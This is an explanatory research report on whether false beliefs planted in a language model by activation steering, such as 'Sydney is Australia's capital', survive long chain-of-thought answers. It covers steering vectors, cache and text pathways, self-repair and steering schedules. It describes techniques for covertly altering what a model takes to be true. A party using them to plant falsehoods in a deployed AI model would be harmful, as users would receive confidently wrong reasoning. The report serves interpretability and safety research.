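# Do beliefs injected by activation steering survive chain-of-thought reasoning?

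## What is a steered belief, and what would it mean for it to last?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing the weights it learned in training. As the model processes text, an experimenter adds a chosen vector, a long list of numbers, to its internal state. A well-chosen vector can make the model act as if something false were true. But many models now write long answers, often after pages of reasoning, and a vector that changes the next word may no longer control what the model writes three paragraphs later.

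In an invented example, an experimenter steers a model to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asks it whether Adelaide or the Australian capital is farther from Melbourne by air. Adelaide is roughly 640 kilometres away, Canberra (the real capital) roughly 470, and Sydney roughly 710. The model's original belief, the one it acts on without steering, therefore leads to the answer "Adelaide", and the steered belief leads to "the capital". Either way, the model has to settle on a capital, recall two distances and compare them, and it could lose the false belief at any of those steps.

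### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, processes them. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, there are 32 layers and each token's vector has 4,096 numbers (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*).

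After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Once a steered model has written "Sydney", that word is part of its input and is processed like any other.

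A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. An instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow requests, will write one if the prompt asks for it ("Let's think step by step"). A reasoning model writes one by default, because its developers have used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, to make it reason at length before answering. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that this training shapes the chain of thought to help earn the reward, so a steering result from an instruction-tuned model may not hold for reasoning models.

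### Finding a direction and adding it

The usual recipe for a steering vector is subtraction. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in the respect of interest, records the residual stream at the same layer for each text, averages within each set, and takes one average from the other:

v = (mean activation for class A) − (mean activation for class B)

This is the difference-of-means direction. In the Australian example, class A might hold texts in which Sydney is the capital, and class B the same texts with Canberra. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wanted a more general direction, so they put true statements in one class and false ones in the other, using simple claims about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, build the two classes from pairs with the same prompt but different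 responses.

Researchers can use the direction to read the model's activations or to change them. A belief probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether the model takes a statement to be true, or which answer it holds. With a difference-of-means direction, the prediction depends only on how far a new activation lies along v. Cox and colleagues placed probes of this kind at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning starts, in five small instruction-tuned models doing four kinds of task with two possible answers. On most tasks the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On logical deduction, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning helped the models most on that task, so it makes sense that the answer was harder to predict in advance.

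To push the model, the experimenter adds the same direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream vector at a particular layer and token, h′ is the vector that replaces it, and α (alpha) is the steering strength. In the four models that Raj steered, the best layers were near the middle of the stack for three (layers 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1) and higher up for Qwen2.5 7B (17 to 19 of 28). The strength sets the size and sign of the push, so with the vector above, a positive α pushes toward Sydney and a negative one toward Canberra. The same α can be a small push in one paper and a large one in another, because the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream vary across layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of h. The vector may be added only at the last token of the prompt,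 in which case the push ends before the answer begins, or at every token the model writes.

Nobody knows the best layer and strength for steering beforehand, so a reported success is often the best result of a search. In the experiments of Hundia and colleagues, a full search took 110 steered runs for each behaviour, covering 22 layers at five strengths.

### What counts as a belief

For this report, a model believes a statement if it answers and acts as if the statement were true. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) covers the answering part with a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if it "consistently outputs P or text strings of similar content" when asked directly about P.

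Acting on a belief takes more than stating it. If a steered model names Sydney as Australia's capital but still sends a tourist to Canberra to see the parliament, steering has changed one reply and not much else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built tests like this for false facts, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, and had a second model judge which temperature the result fitted better. Their tests would suit steering well, but their results may not carry over to it, because they implanted the facts mostly by further training on made-up documents, which alters the weights.

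Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the behavioural definition picks out anything real. They put the same case to a model in 16 ways, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, they fitted a single number, a degree of belief, to some of the responses and used it to predict the others. With highly capable models, the number put the remaining responses in the right order in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse, so "belief" may be a loose fit for the models that Hundia and colleagues, Raj, and Cox and colleagues steered, all of which had fewer than ten billion parameters.

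Herrmann and Levinstein argue that behaviour is weak evidence of belief in a system that cannot collect on a bet. They look instead for an internal representation of truth that is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used when the model produces text.

### Four ways it can end

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria apply to beliefs at a single moment and leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be during one run. Stability is easier to define for a steered belief, because the model has a known original belief to return to. The invented model's run on the Melbourne question could end in any of four ways.

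| Outcome | What the model might write | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | "The capital is Sydney, about 710 km from Melbourne. Adelaide is about 640 km away." | The capital |
| Reversion | "The capital is Sydney. Wait, parliament sits in Canberra, which is only about 470 km away." | Adelaide |
| Hedged answer | "If the capital is Sydney, then the capital is farther. If it is Canberra, then Adelaide is." | None, or both |
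| Collapse | "Sydney the harbour Sydney Sydney the Sydney" | None |

A model can mention both the true and the false version of a fact and still commit to one. Slocum and colleagues show the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, after training on the cake falsehood, acknowledging that 350°F is common advice and then settling on 450°F. That counts as persistence, despite the doubts along the way. You also can't tell from the final answer how the model reached it. A steered model might reason correctly about Canberra throughout and still answer "the capital", which is non-entailment. Or it might invent premises that make the steered answer follow, which is confabulation. Cox and colleagues give a real case of confabulation, in which a model steered toward answering "yes, this sentence is plausible" supported that answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The vector targeted the answer,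 not the belief about Messi.

A model that is breaking down under steering can also appear to hold a lasting belief. In experiments on summarising text, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) describes two stages of decay as the steering gets stronger. The model first makes up facts that suit the steering, and only later falls into loops of repeated words. In the first stage it writes fluent falsehoods, which look just like a firmly held false belief. Cox and colleagues raise a related problem with flip rates, the share of cases in which steering changes the final answer. On a balanced two-way question, a model that is guessing will flip its answer about half the time. To check for this, they added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction and measured how often it flipped the answer. At high strengths, its flip rate levelled off at around a half. A flip rate of 50 per cent therefore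 means little without the rate for a random direction at the same strength.

Beliefs also vary without steering. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability more than once after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the passages. Those cases were uncertain, and a model's belief about Australia's capital should vary far less. Still, one steered run that ends in Canberra is weak evidence of reversion, so the experimenter needs many runs with the vector and many without.

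There is some theory on which way to expect things to go. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a belief as the probability a model gives to a concept, and steering as a change in the starting odds. On a logarithmic scale the pieces simply add up:

log odds of the belief = starting log odds + shift from steering + evidence in the text

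The shift from steering stays the same size however long the text gets, while the evidence can keep growing. They tested the idea mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using Yes or No questions about personality that followed up to 128 examples in the prompt, and their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities the model gave. The model wrote no reasoning in those tests. If its own sentences count as evidence in the same way, every true fact it recalls about Canberra would weigh against the fixed shift, and a few early sentences about Sydney would reinforce it. A steered belief could then either fade or grow stronger, and the first few sentences would matter a lot.

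### Why a one-word test is not enough

The best-known evidence that steering can change what a model treats as true comes from a test that measures only the next word. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models a few statements about Spanish vocabulary labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement, and measured the probabilities of the two labels as the next word. They added their truth direction to the residual stream at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. On their scale, 0 means that steering had no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the statement as confidently as if its truth value were the opposite. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction built from sentences about cities scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. *MURANO* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such experiments, reports 0.88 and 0.98 for the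 same test.

The effect is large and replicates, but the model never had to do anything with the falsehood. It did not have to translate a menu with the wrong word for meat, or notice that the translation made no sense. If the Sydney belief fades after one sentence, a one-word test shows that the vector can set one word, but gives little evidence about what governs the model's reasoning. That fading would also weaken the case that a probe along the same direction measures what the model believes, because experiments like this one are a large part of that case.

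*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes multiple choice as the predominant way of evaluating steering and its effect on open-ended text as understudied. Comparisons of the two have given mixed results. Hundia and colleagues found that a low-compute method for picking the best layer worked about as well for full responses as for single letters, but their method for predicting whether steering would work on a particular example did not carry over to full responses. Raj chose settings on multiple-choice questions, then had another model score free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Flattery of the user changed as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way the vector pointed. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer reached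 the 4,096-token limit before finishing.

These are behaviours rather than beliefs, and each score covers a whole answer, so the scores cannot show whether a belief returns partway through. They do show that a vector which reliably steers the model to the right multiple-choice letter can have a different effect, or no useful effect, when the model has to write at length.

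## How does a change at one token reach later tokens?

A model runs again for each token it writes, so whether the false belief about Sydney lasts to the end of the Melbourne question depends on how steering in one run affects later runs. This can happen in three ways. The software can add the vector again at each new token, later tokens can attend to the steered ones, and the steered model can write different words, which then become part of its input.

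### The three routes

In the simplest, direct route, the experimenter adds the steering vector αv again at each new token. The vector's influence doesn't have to carry over from earlier tokens, and the added vector is the same size at the thousandth token as at the first. This direct influence ends as soon as the experimenter stops steering.

The cache route runs through attention. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head turns a token's residual stream into three smaller vectors called a query, a key and a value. The head scores every token so far by comparing its key with the newest token's query, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The newest token receives the weighted average of all the values. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache. If the experimenter steered a token, the layers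 above the steering computed its keys and values from a shifted vector, and these stay in the cache after the steering stops. Layers below the steering stored the normal keys and values. A vector added in a late layer therefore alters the cache for only a few layers, and one added after the last layer doesn't alter it at all.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that uses only this route. The method processes the prompt normally, changes the stored keys and values of one prompt token at every layer, and then generates text. Later tokens attend to the altered entries, so a single edit keeps affecting the text.

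The text route needs no trace of the vector inside the model, only words such as "The capital is Sydney" in the answer so far. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's maths. The vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not change the cache, and it mostly raised the probability that an answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

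### How much attention one steered token gets

A toy calculation shows when the cache route should fade. A head converts scores into shares with the softmax function:

share of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose the experimenter steers one token in a 20-token text, and the attention head gives every token the same score. The steered token gets 1/20 of the attention, or 5%. When the text has grown to 2,000 tokens, the steered token gets 0.05%, so the newest token picks up a hundredth as much of the shift. The effect of a one-off edit would shrink this way even if nothing in the model counteracted it.

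Now suppose the head scores the steered token 5 points higher than the rest. Since exp(5) is about 148, that token gets as much attention weight as 148 of the others combined. In the text of 2,000 tokens, its share is 148/(148 + 1,999), or about 7%, which is more than the 5% it got among 20 tokens with equal scores. The same edit can therefore vanish for one head and stay strong for another, depending on whether the head scores the steered token well above the rest. The calculation covers one head and leaves out relays, in which a token that attended to the steered one passes on part of the shift through its own keys and values.

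Attention to steered tokens is diluted as the text grows mainly when the edit is made only once. If the experimenter steers one token in every 25 and all tokens have equal attention scores, steered tokens get 4% of the attention at any length. Steering every token can instead make the edits compound across layers and tokens until the text breaks down. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* gives this as the reason for editing the cache only once.

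Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a head that singles out the steered token. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which the model reads a series of moves and writes down the state of the puzzle after each one. Part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one of the written states, they changed the residual stream at layer 12 to encode the opposite bit but left the printed token alone, so the text and the hidden state held different values. When the two values led to different next states, the model followed the hidden value 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. After random edits of the same kind, it followed the hidden value about 2% of the time.

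They then looked for the attention link that carried the edit. In the first version, cutting one link at layer 22, from the edited token to the place where the model writes the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. In the second version, the strongest single link accounted for 24% of the effect, and four links together for about 69%. When the model in the second version wrote the rest of its working itself, it stayed on the edited branch in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. By then its own text contained the altered states, so the edit was also reaching later tokens through the text. The changed assumption governed several steps of reasoning, which is close to what a persistent steered belief would look like. But fine-tuning had taught this model to write down each state and compute the next one from it, and an ordinary model may not follow its written steps as closely.

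### What later layers do to the push

A steered token can pass on only the part of the steering effect that remains after later layers have processed it, and some of those layers counteract it, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Then they measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original top answer. Often another attention layer contributed more than before, and the small neural networks in late layers, which normally hold the top answer down, did so less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, together they made up for about 70% of the loss.

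"Repair" suggests that the model detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition is there all along. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether simple statements were true or false, and found that in each model one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They moved those neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they would have for the opposite statement, and measured what later components did. Each later component's effect on the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

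effect = baseline + γ × (signal from the main neurons)

A component with a negative γ acts as a counterweight to the main signal. In a normal run, it pushes slightly against the verdict. This push weakens as the main signal weakens, and it reverses to favor the right verdict once the signal points far enough toward the wrong one. Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could reach, 52 were counterweights, while 16 had a positive γ and reinforced the signal.

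This is the closest the self-repair work comes to a test on beliefs, and it gives a reason to expect that resistance to a steered falsehood would grow in proportion to the strength of the steering, with part of the effect still getting through. The counterweights would resist true and false beliefs alike, since they oppose whatever the main neurons signal. The linear relationship held only within the neurons' normal range of values, and Ahmad and colleagues measured a single word, so the result may not apply to long answers.

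Layers also oppose each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. When they amplified a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. For a small push Δ, the next layer adds roughly λΔ, where λ depends on the direction of the push, so the residual stream ends up with (1 + λ)Δ. The next layer cancels the push if λ = −1 and increases it by half if λ = 0.5. Among the main directions of a layer's output, they found clusters of λ near both values.

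They suggest that this correction may be why steering often requires very large vectors, though they did not test steering vectors. This fits measurements by Shih and colleagues, who built vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The two vectors they examined were 77 and 26 times as long as the change the task itself normally produces at that layer. When scaled down to the normal length, these vectors had under 2% of the reference effect.

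Sinii and colleagues compared the residual stream with and without their steering vector at every layer after the injection, and checked whether the vector shifted different tokens in the same direction. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, then fell, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the last layer. The shifts kept a common direction through the last layer, but cosine similarity ignores length, so it doesn't measure how large they remained.

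Shih and colleagues tested the same thing by adding a task vector at an early layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector at about layer 22 of 28 or later in Qwen2.5-7B, or about layer 18 of 32 or later in Llama 3.1 8B. Through most of its layers, then, the model had not converted the vector into other activity that could produce the effect without it.

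Some vectors fade before they affect the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model along the direction of a happiness probe. When the vector was added at one layer, probes stopped detecting it a few layers later and the model's behaviour did not change. When it was added at a range of layers, the effect reached the output. Sinii and colleagues' vectors may have behaved differently because their training rewarded vectors that changed the answer, and a vector that faded before the output would have received no reward.

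Self-repair happens within each forward pass, before the model chooses the next token, so it should weaken a steered belief from the first token on. It gives little reason to expect a belief to hold for three paragraphs and then collapse. However, Patrawala and colleagues found that more layers oppose their neighbours later in a text, with about one extra correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of context. The same steering vector might therefore have slightly less effect late in a long answer, though they did not test this.

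### Telling the routes apart

An experimenter can close the routes one at a time.

| Set-up | Direct route | Cache route | Text route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer throughout | open | open | open |
| Switch steering off partway | closed | open | open |
| Replay the steered text in the unsteered model | closed | closed | open |
| Steer the model while it reads text written without steering, then switch off | closed | open | closed |

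Switching steering off partway is the most common of these methods, but it cannot separate the last two routes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) therefore leaves open whether a lasting internal state or the written tokens carry the effect of a brief edit. Replay separates them by running the finished text through the model from the beginning with steering off, which builds a clean cache for exactly the same words. The comparison is fair because caching itself does not change the output. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that six models wrote the same 30 tokens with a stored cache and with everything recomputed at each step.

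In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used replay on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. Such models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" to check their work, and the vector pushed the model to continue the solution instead. Vitenko scaled the vector to the same length as the residual stream vector and added it at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3 to 5% of tokens, or about 36 per answer. In a first test on 120 questions, mostly school maths, Vitenko looked for fading by counting the paragraphs that opened with a sign of doubt.

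| Paragraph in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th to 10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th to 15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th to 20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st to 30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st to 50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect was as complete in the last group as in the first. Paragraphs kept their usual length and repetition fell, so there was no sign of collapse.

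The replay shows why the effect of steering lasted. Vitenko took 789 steered answers to hard questions, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each through the model twice, once with the vector added at the same breaks and once without it. For tokens directly after a steered break, about 1% of the total, the vector changed the token's probability by a median factor of 793. The vector could reach all the other tokens only through the cache, and there the median ratio was 1.00. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of these tokens and exceeded 10 for only 30 of them. So the steering worked by directly affecting the next token at every break, and through the words that followed, while the edits stored in the cache had very little effect. The absence of fading is therefore good evidence about repeated steering, but almost none about how long a single edit would last.

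*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found a much stronger cache route in an experiment on choices. Models wrote short passages about two made-up zones over twelve turns. During the turns for one zone, the researchers steered the model with a vector for good or bad feelings, built from passages about states such as contentment and dread. They then switched steering off and asked the model to pick a zone. When an unsteered model reread the steered passages, the text alone shifted its choice (the text route). Keeping the original cache shifted the choice further, although the visible text was identical.

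To rule out an effect through the text as well, Berg and Kaiser then had the model write all its passages without steering and added the vector only while it reread the passages about one zone. The model's choice still shifted, and it shifted more at higher doses, while random directions had much smaller effects that averaged out near zero. This effect through the cache was robust in all seven models except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. It was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the models seem to have attached the feeling to the zone. This association is a little like a belief that the zone is a good place, but the zone labels were meaningless, so the models had no original belief to resist it.

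The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Berg and Kaiser steered about half of the conversation, while Vitenko steered a few tokens in every hundred. Berg and Kaiser also measured one decision about what they had steered, so the steered turns were relevant to it and likely to get high attention scores. Vitenko averaged over every token, and most tokens in a maths answer don't depend on whether the model was inclined to check its work a page earlier. The average can therefore hide effects on the few tokens that do. The 0.9% of tokens outside the narrow band come to roughly 17,000, or about 22 per answer.

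The answer to the Melbourne question depends on the words that name the capital and its distance. Attention heads at those words may well give high scores to "Australia" and "capital" in the prompt, and a steered belief stored at those prompt words could decide the answer while leaving nearly every other word unchanged. To check, an experimenter could run the question under all four set-ups in the first table above and compare the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" at the point where the model names the capital.

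## Is steering one token enough, or must every token be steered?

To make a model treat Sydney as Australia's capital, an experimenter has to choose which vector to add and which tokens to add it to. The choice of tokens is the steering schedule. If the experimenter steers only the last prompt token, the belief has to persist through the cache and the generated text for the rest of the answer. Steering every token applies the vector until the answer ends, but it can damage the text.

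### The schedules in use

Activation addition, one of the first steering methods, dates from 2023 and steered only a few positions in the prompt. Its vector came from a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive activation addition, which followed, builds its vector by averaging over a large set of contrasting examples and adds it at every token after the prompt. The rationale was that averaging removes noise, so the vector captures the trait more closely. By that reasoning, there was less reason to expect the vector to work especially well at one position, and it made more sense to treat it as a general push toward one kind of output.

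Most methods now steer every generated token. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) object in *Right Token, Right Time* that many tokens already fit the target behaviour. Steering those tokens changes little, but it still moves the residual stream away from the values it took in training and makes the text less fluent.

At the other extreme, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) steers only the last prompt token, and adds nothing during the answer, on questions where the user has suggested a wrong answer. The researchers choose the layer and strength that most raise the score of the correct answer relative to the suggested one. This method steers factual answers, but it pushes toward the truth, in line with what the model already knows. The score also covers only the next token.

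Reasoning models separate their steps with blank lines, which are natural places to intervene. *SEAL* (2025) uses keywords to sort these steps into those that carry out the solution, those that check it and those that switch to another approach. Its vector is the average activation for the first kind minus the average for the other two. According to *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), SEAL adds this vector only at the blank line that closes each step. *RankGuide* (2026) steers at the same points to influence the course of the reasoning without disturbing individual words. Vitenko also steered at paragraph breaks, but only from the 256th token of the reasoning onward, so the model began its answer unsteered. All three vectors target habits of reasoning rather than facts.

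### Why one token could stand in for a prompt

A prompt comes only at the start but can still shape an answer thousands of tokens later. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Xudong Zhu and Zhihui Zhu ask whether brief steering can have a similarly lasting effect. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token, continues for a set number of tokens and then stops.

They begin with a theorem about a single attention head. Suppose that someone adds one word to the end of the prompt. The head's output is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens so far, and the new word brings a weight and a value of its own. Now suppose that the experimenter leaves the prompt alone and shifts the residual stream of its last token instead. The shift changes that token's key, and therefore its weight, and it also changes its value. The head's output will be the same in both cases if the shifted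 token has

new weight = a₁ + a₂

new value = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and v₁ are the last token's original weight and value, and a₂ and v₂ are those of the added word. The weights here are the ones before the head scales them to add up to 1. In effect, one token does the work of two.

For example, let the last token have weight 1 and value 0, the added word weight 3 and value 4, and the rest of the text weight 6 and value 1. The head's output is then (0 + 12 + 6)/10 = 1.8. Replacing the last token and the added word with a single token of weight 4 and value 3 gives the same output, (12 + 6)/10 = 1.8. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable shift exists as long as some direction in the residual stream changes the token's weight without changing its value. The experimenter can then set the value first and correct the weight separately.

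The shift fits one query, but each new token brings a different one. The match still holds if the new query preserves both the weight of the added word relative to the last prompt token and the factor by which steering multiplies the last token's weight. Each of these ratios depends on one direction in query space, so the query can vary freely in all the others. When it moves along those two directions, the error is at most proportional to how far it moves. Longer prompts and longer steering spans generally add more directions that can cause error. In measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error was very small where the theory predicted a match, grew with distance from that match, and tended to be larger with more prompt or steered tokens.

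This falls far short of showing that steering is equivalent to prompting. The same shift has to work for every head in the layer, and Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head case where each head has a shift that works but no single shift works for both. The theorem also doesn't cover a full pass through the model, because steering in one layer changes the input to the next. The ideal shift also depends on the exact prompt. In practice, Zhu and Zhu steer with an ordinary difference-of-means vector, which in OLMo points only partly in the same direction as the ideal shift.

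Even if steering perfectly matched the effect of adding a few words to the prompt, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it would have limited value for injecting a belief. A model can read those words, recall that the capital is Canberra, and say so.

### What Prefix Steering achieved

Zhu and Zhu first varied the duration of steering on OLMo 3 7B. They measured control as the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that the model did not help with, and capability as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For each duration, they tried vectors 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times as long as a typical residual stream vector and kept the strength that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability. Steering only a short prefix gave most of the control of full steering and reduced capability less.

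One of their examples shows how steering a single token can be enough. A user asks how to adapt a published synthesis to isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. When steered only at the last prompt token, the model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. It predicts each later token from text that includes "Sorry", and text that begins this way rarely continues with a recipe.

Extra strength can partly make up for a short duration. If the attention weights stay fixed, the strength that one token needs is

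strength for one token = strength per token × (total weight of the steered tokens / weight of the one token)

If 128 steered tokens got equal attention, one token would need 128 times the strength to match them. A smaller multiple is enough when the attention head favours that token. In OLMo, the strength this formula predicts came closest, of those tested, to matching 128 tokens of weaker steering. However, the formula only matches the output of attention in one layer, and an exact match might also reproduce the damage that full steering does.

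The wider evaluation used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Besides refusal, the targets were positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Steering a one- or five-token prefix often gave much of the control of full steering with less loss of capability. On OLMo 3 7B, five tokens gave stronger control than one, and full steering sometimes gave even more. Zhu and Zhu also tried decaying the strength linearly to zero, decaying it exponentially, and two methods that set a new strength at each token. Some of these gave more control than a short prefix, but none was consistently better on both control and capability. The comparison is rough because the four strengths tested were a factor of ten apart, and full steering might have done better at an untested strength of 0.3.

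The formatting tests come closest to the question of lasting beliefs, because the target behaviour appears only at the end. The steering vector was the average difference in activations, at the last prompt token, between maths problems with a formatting instruction and the same problems without it. The experimenters steered only the first token or the first five, and the model then worked through the problem in up to 4,096 tokens. A response counted as a success only if its last line was "The answer is" followed by the answer in the required format, either boxed or plain text. Steering so few tokens could still control the last line.

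Prompting worked well for boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers by default. If so, brief steering overrode a default behaviour, and the change lasted through a solution. The models could have stored the instruction in the cache of the steered token and retrieved it at the end, as the models in Berg and Kaiser's experiment did with their feeling about a zone.

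### Letting the strength decay

A gradual fade is a compromise between stopping early and steering throughout. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, proposed one for multi-step reasoning, where a constant push tends to wreck the text. The strength at step t, counting from zero, is

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where ω and k set how quickly it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength is 400 at the first step, 79 at the second and 25 at the third, and it is below 1 by the eighth. This is very nearly Prefix Steering with a soft edge.

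Xie steered two of Google's Gemma 2 base models along a single direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the residual stream into thousands of features. At a constant strength of 600, the smaller model collapsed into repeating "Since Since Since", but at 200 it kept some accuracy. Decaying the strength worked better, and fast decay (k of 3 or 4) beat slow decay. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where an answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output.

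| Set-up | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Decaying steering | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One added word, no steering | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples, no steering | 27.3% | 69.7% |

The added word was "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one, and it accounts for nearly all of the gain. So the vector probably helped mainly by starting the answer with a word that leads into an explanation, and the rest of the solution followed from that text. Sinii and colleagues found something similar with "To". Both results show that a few steered tokens can change an entire solution. But the models already knew how to solve many of these problems step by step, and the reasoning in a correct solution doesn't conflict with steering toward one.

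### When one push is not enough

Grammar provides a simple test of what happens when steering conflicts with the context. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct at every generation step toward a given tense, such as past or future, or a given aspect, such as "was walking" rather than "walked". When the models could write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense in usable text 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen. Aspect was harder, at 66% and 51%. When the models had to repeat a given sentence or convert it to another form, steering often conflicted with the text in the prompt, and success rates ranged from 18% to 73%.

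Another experiment varied which tokens were steered, using three examples per task. In one example, Llama has to repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while a vector pushes it toward the past tense.

| Tokens steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
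| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| Final token at each generation step | It was a day… |

Steering a token mainly affects the choice of the next one. Steering the final prompt token therefore affects the choice of "It", one word too early to change the verb's tense. Steering the generated word "is" comes too late, since the model has already written it. Steering in the prompt works only if it changes every token from which the model could copy the tense. Steering at each step produces "was", but the rest of the sentence becomes incoherent. When the model was free to write any sentence, steering could also change the subject. One prompt normally led to text about a sunset over the ocean, but with steering toward the present tense it led to a young woman describing her vegetarian diet.

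Steering the last prompt token was enough to cause a refusal, but here the effect did not last for even one word. This example covers only a handful of sentences, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Eshraghi and colleagues use a simple model of such fading to analyse their own schedule. Let s be how strongly the residual stream points in the target direction. Leaving out random noise, they assume

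s at the next token = φs + (1 − φ)b + gm

Suppose steering one token raises the steered quantity, s, by g, and a share φ of any departure from the usual level carries over to the next token. If φ is 0.9, a single push keeps about 35% of its effect after ten more tokens and 0.5% after fifty. Steering every token instead holds s at 10g above its usual level. One method therefore tracks how far recent tokens have fallen short of the target and steers more often when the text has drifted for a while. With the same number of steered tokens, it changed behaviour more than other ways of choosing which tokens to steer, particularly when the number was small.

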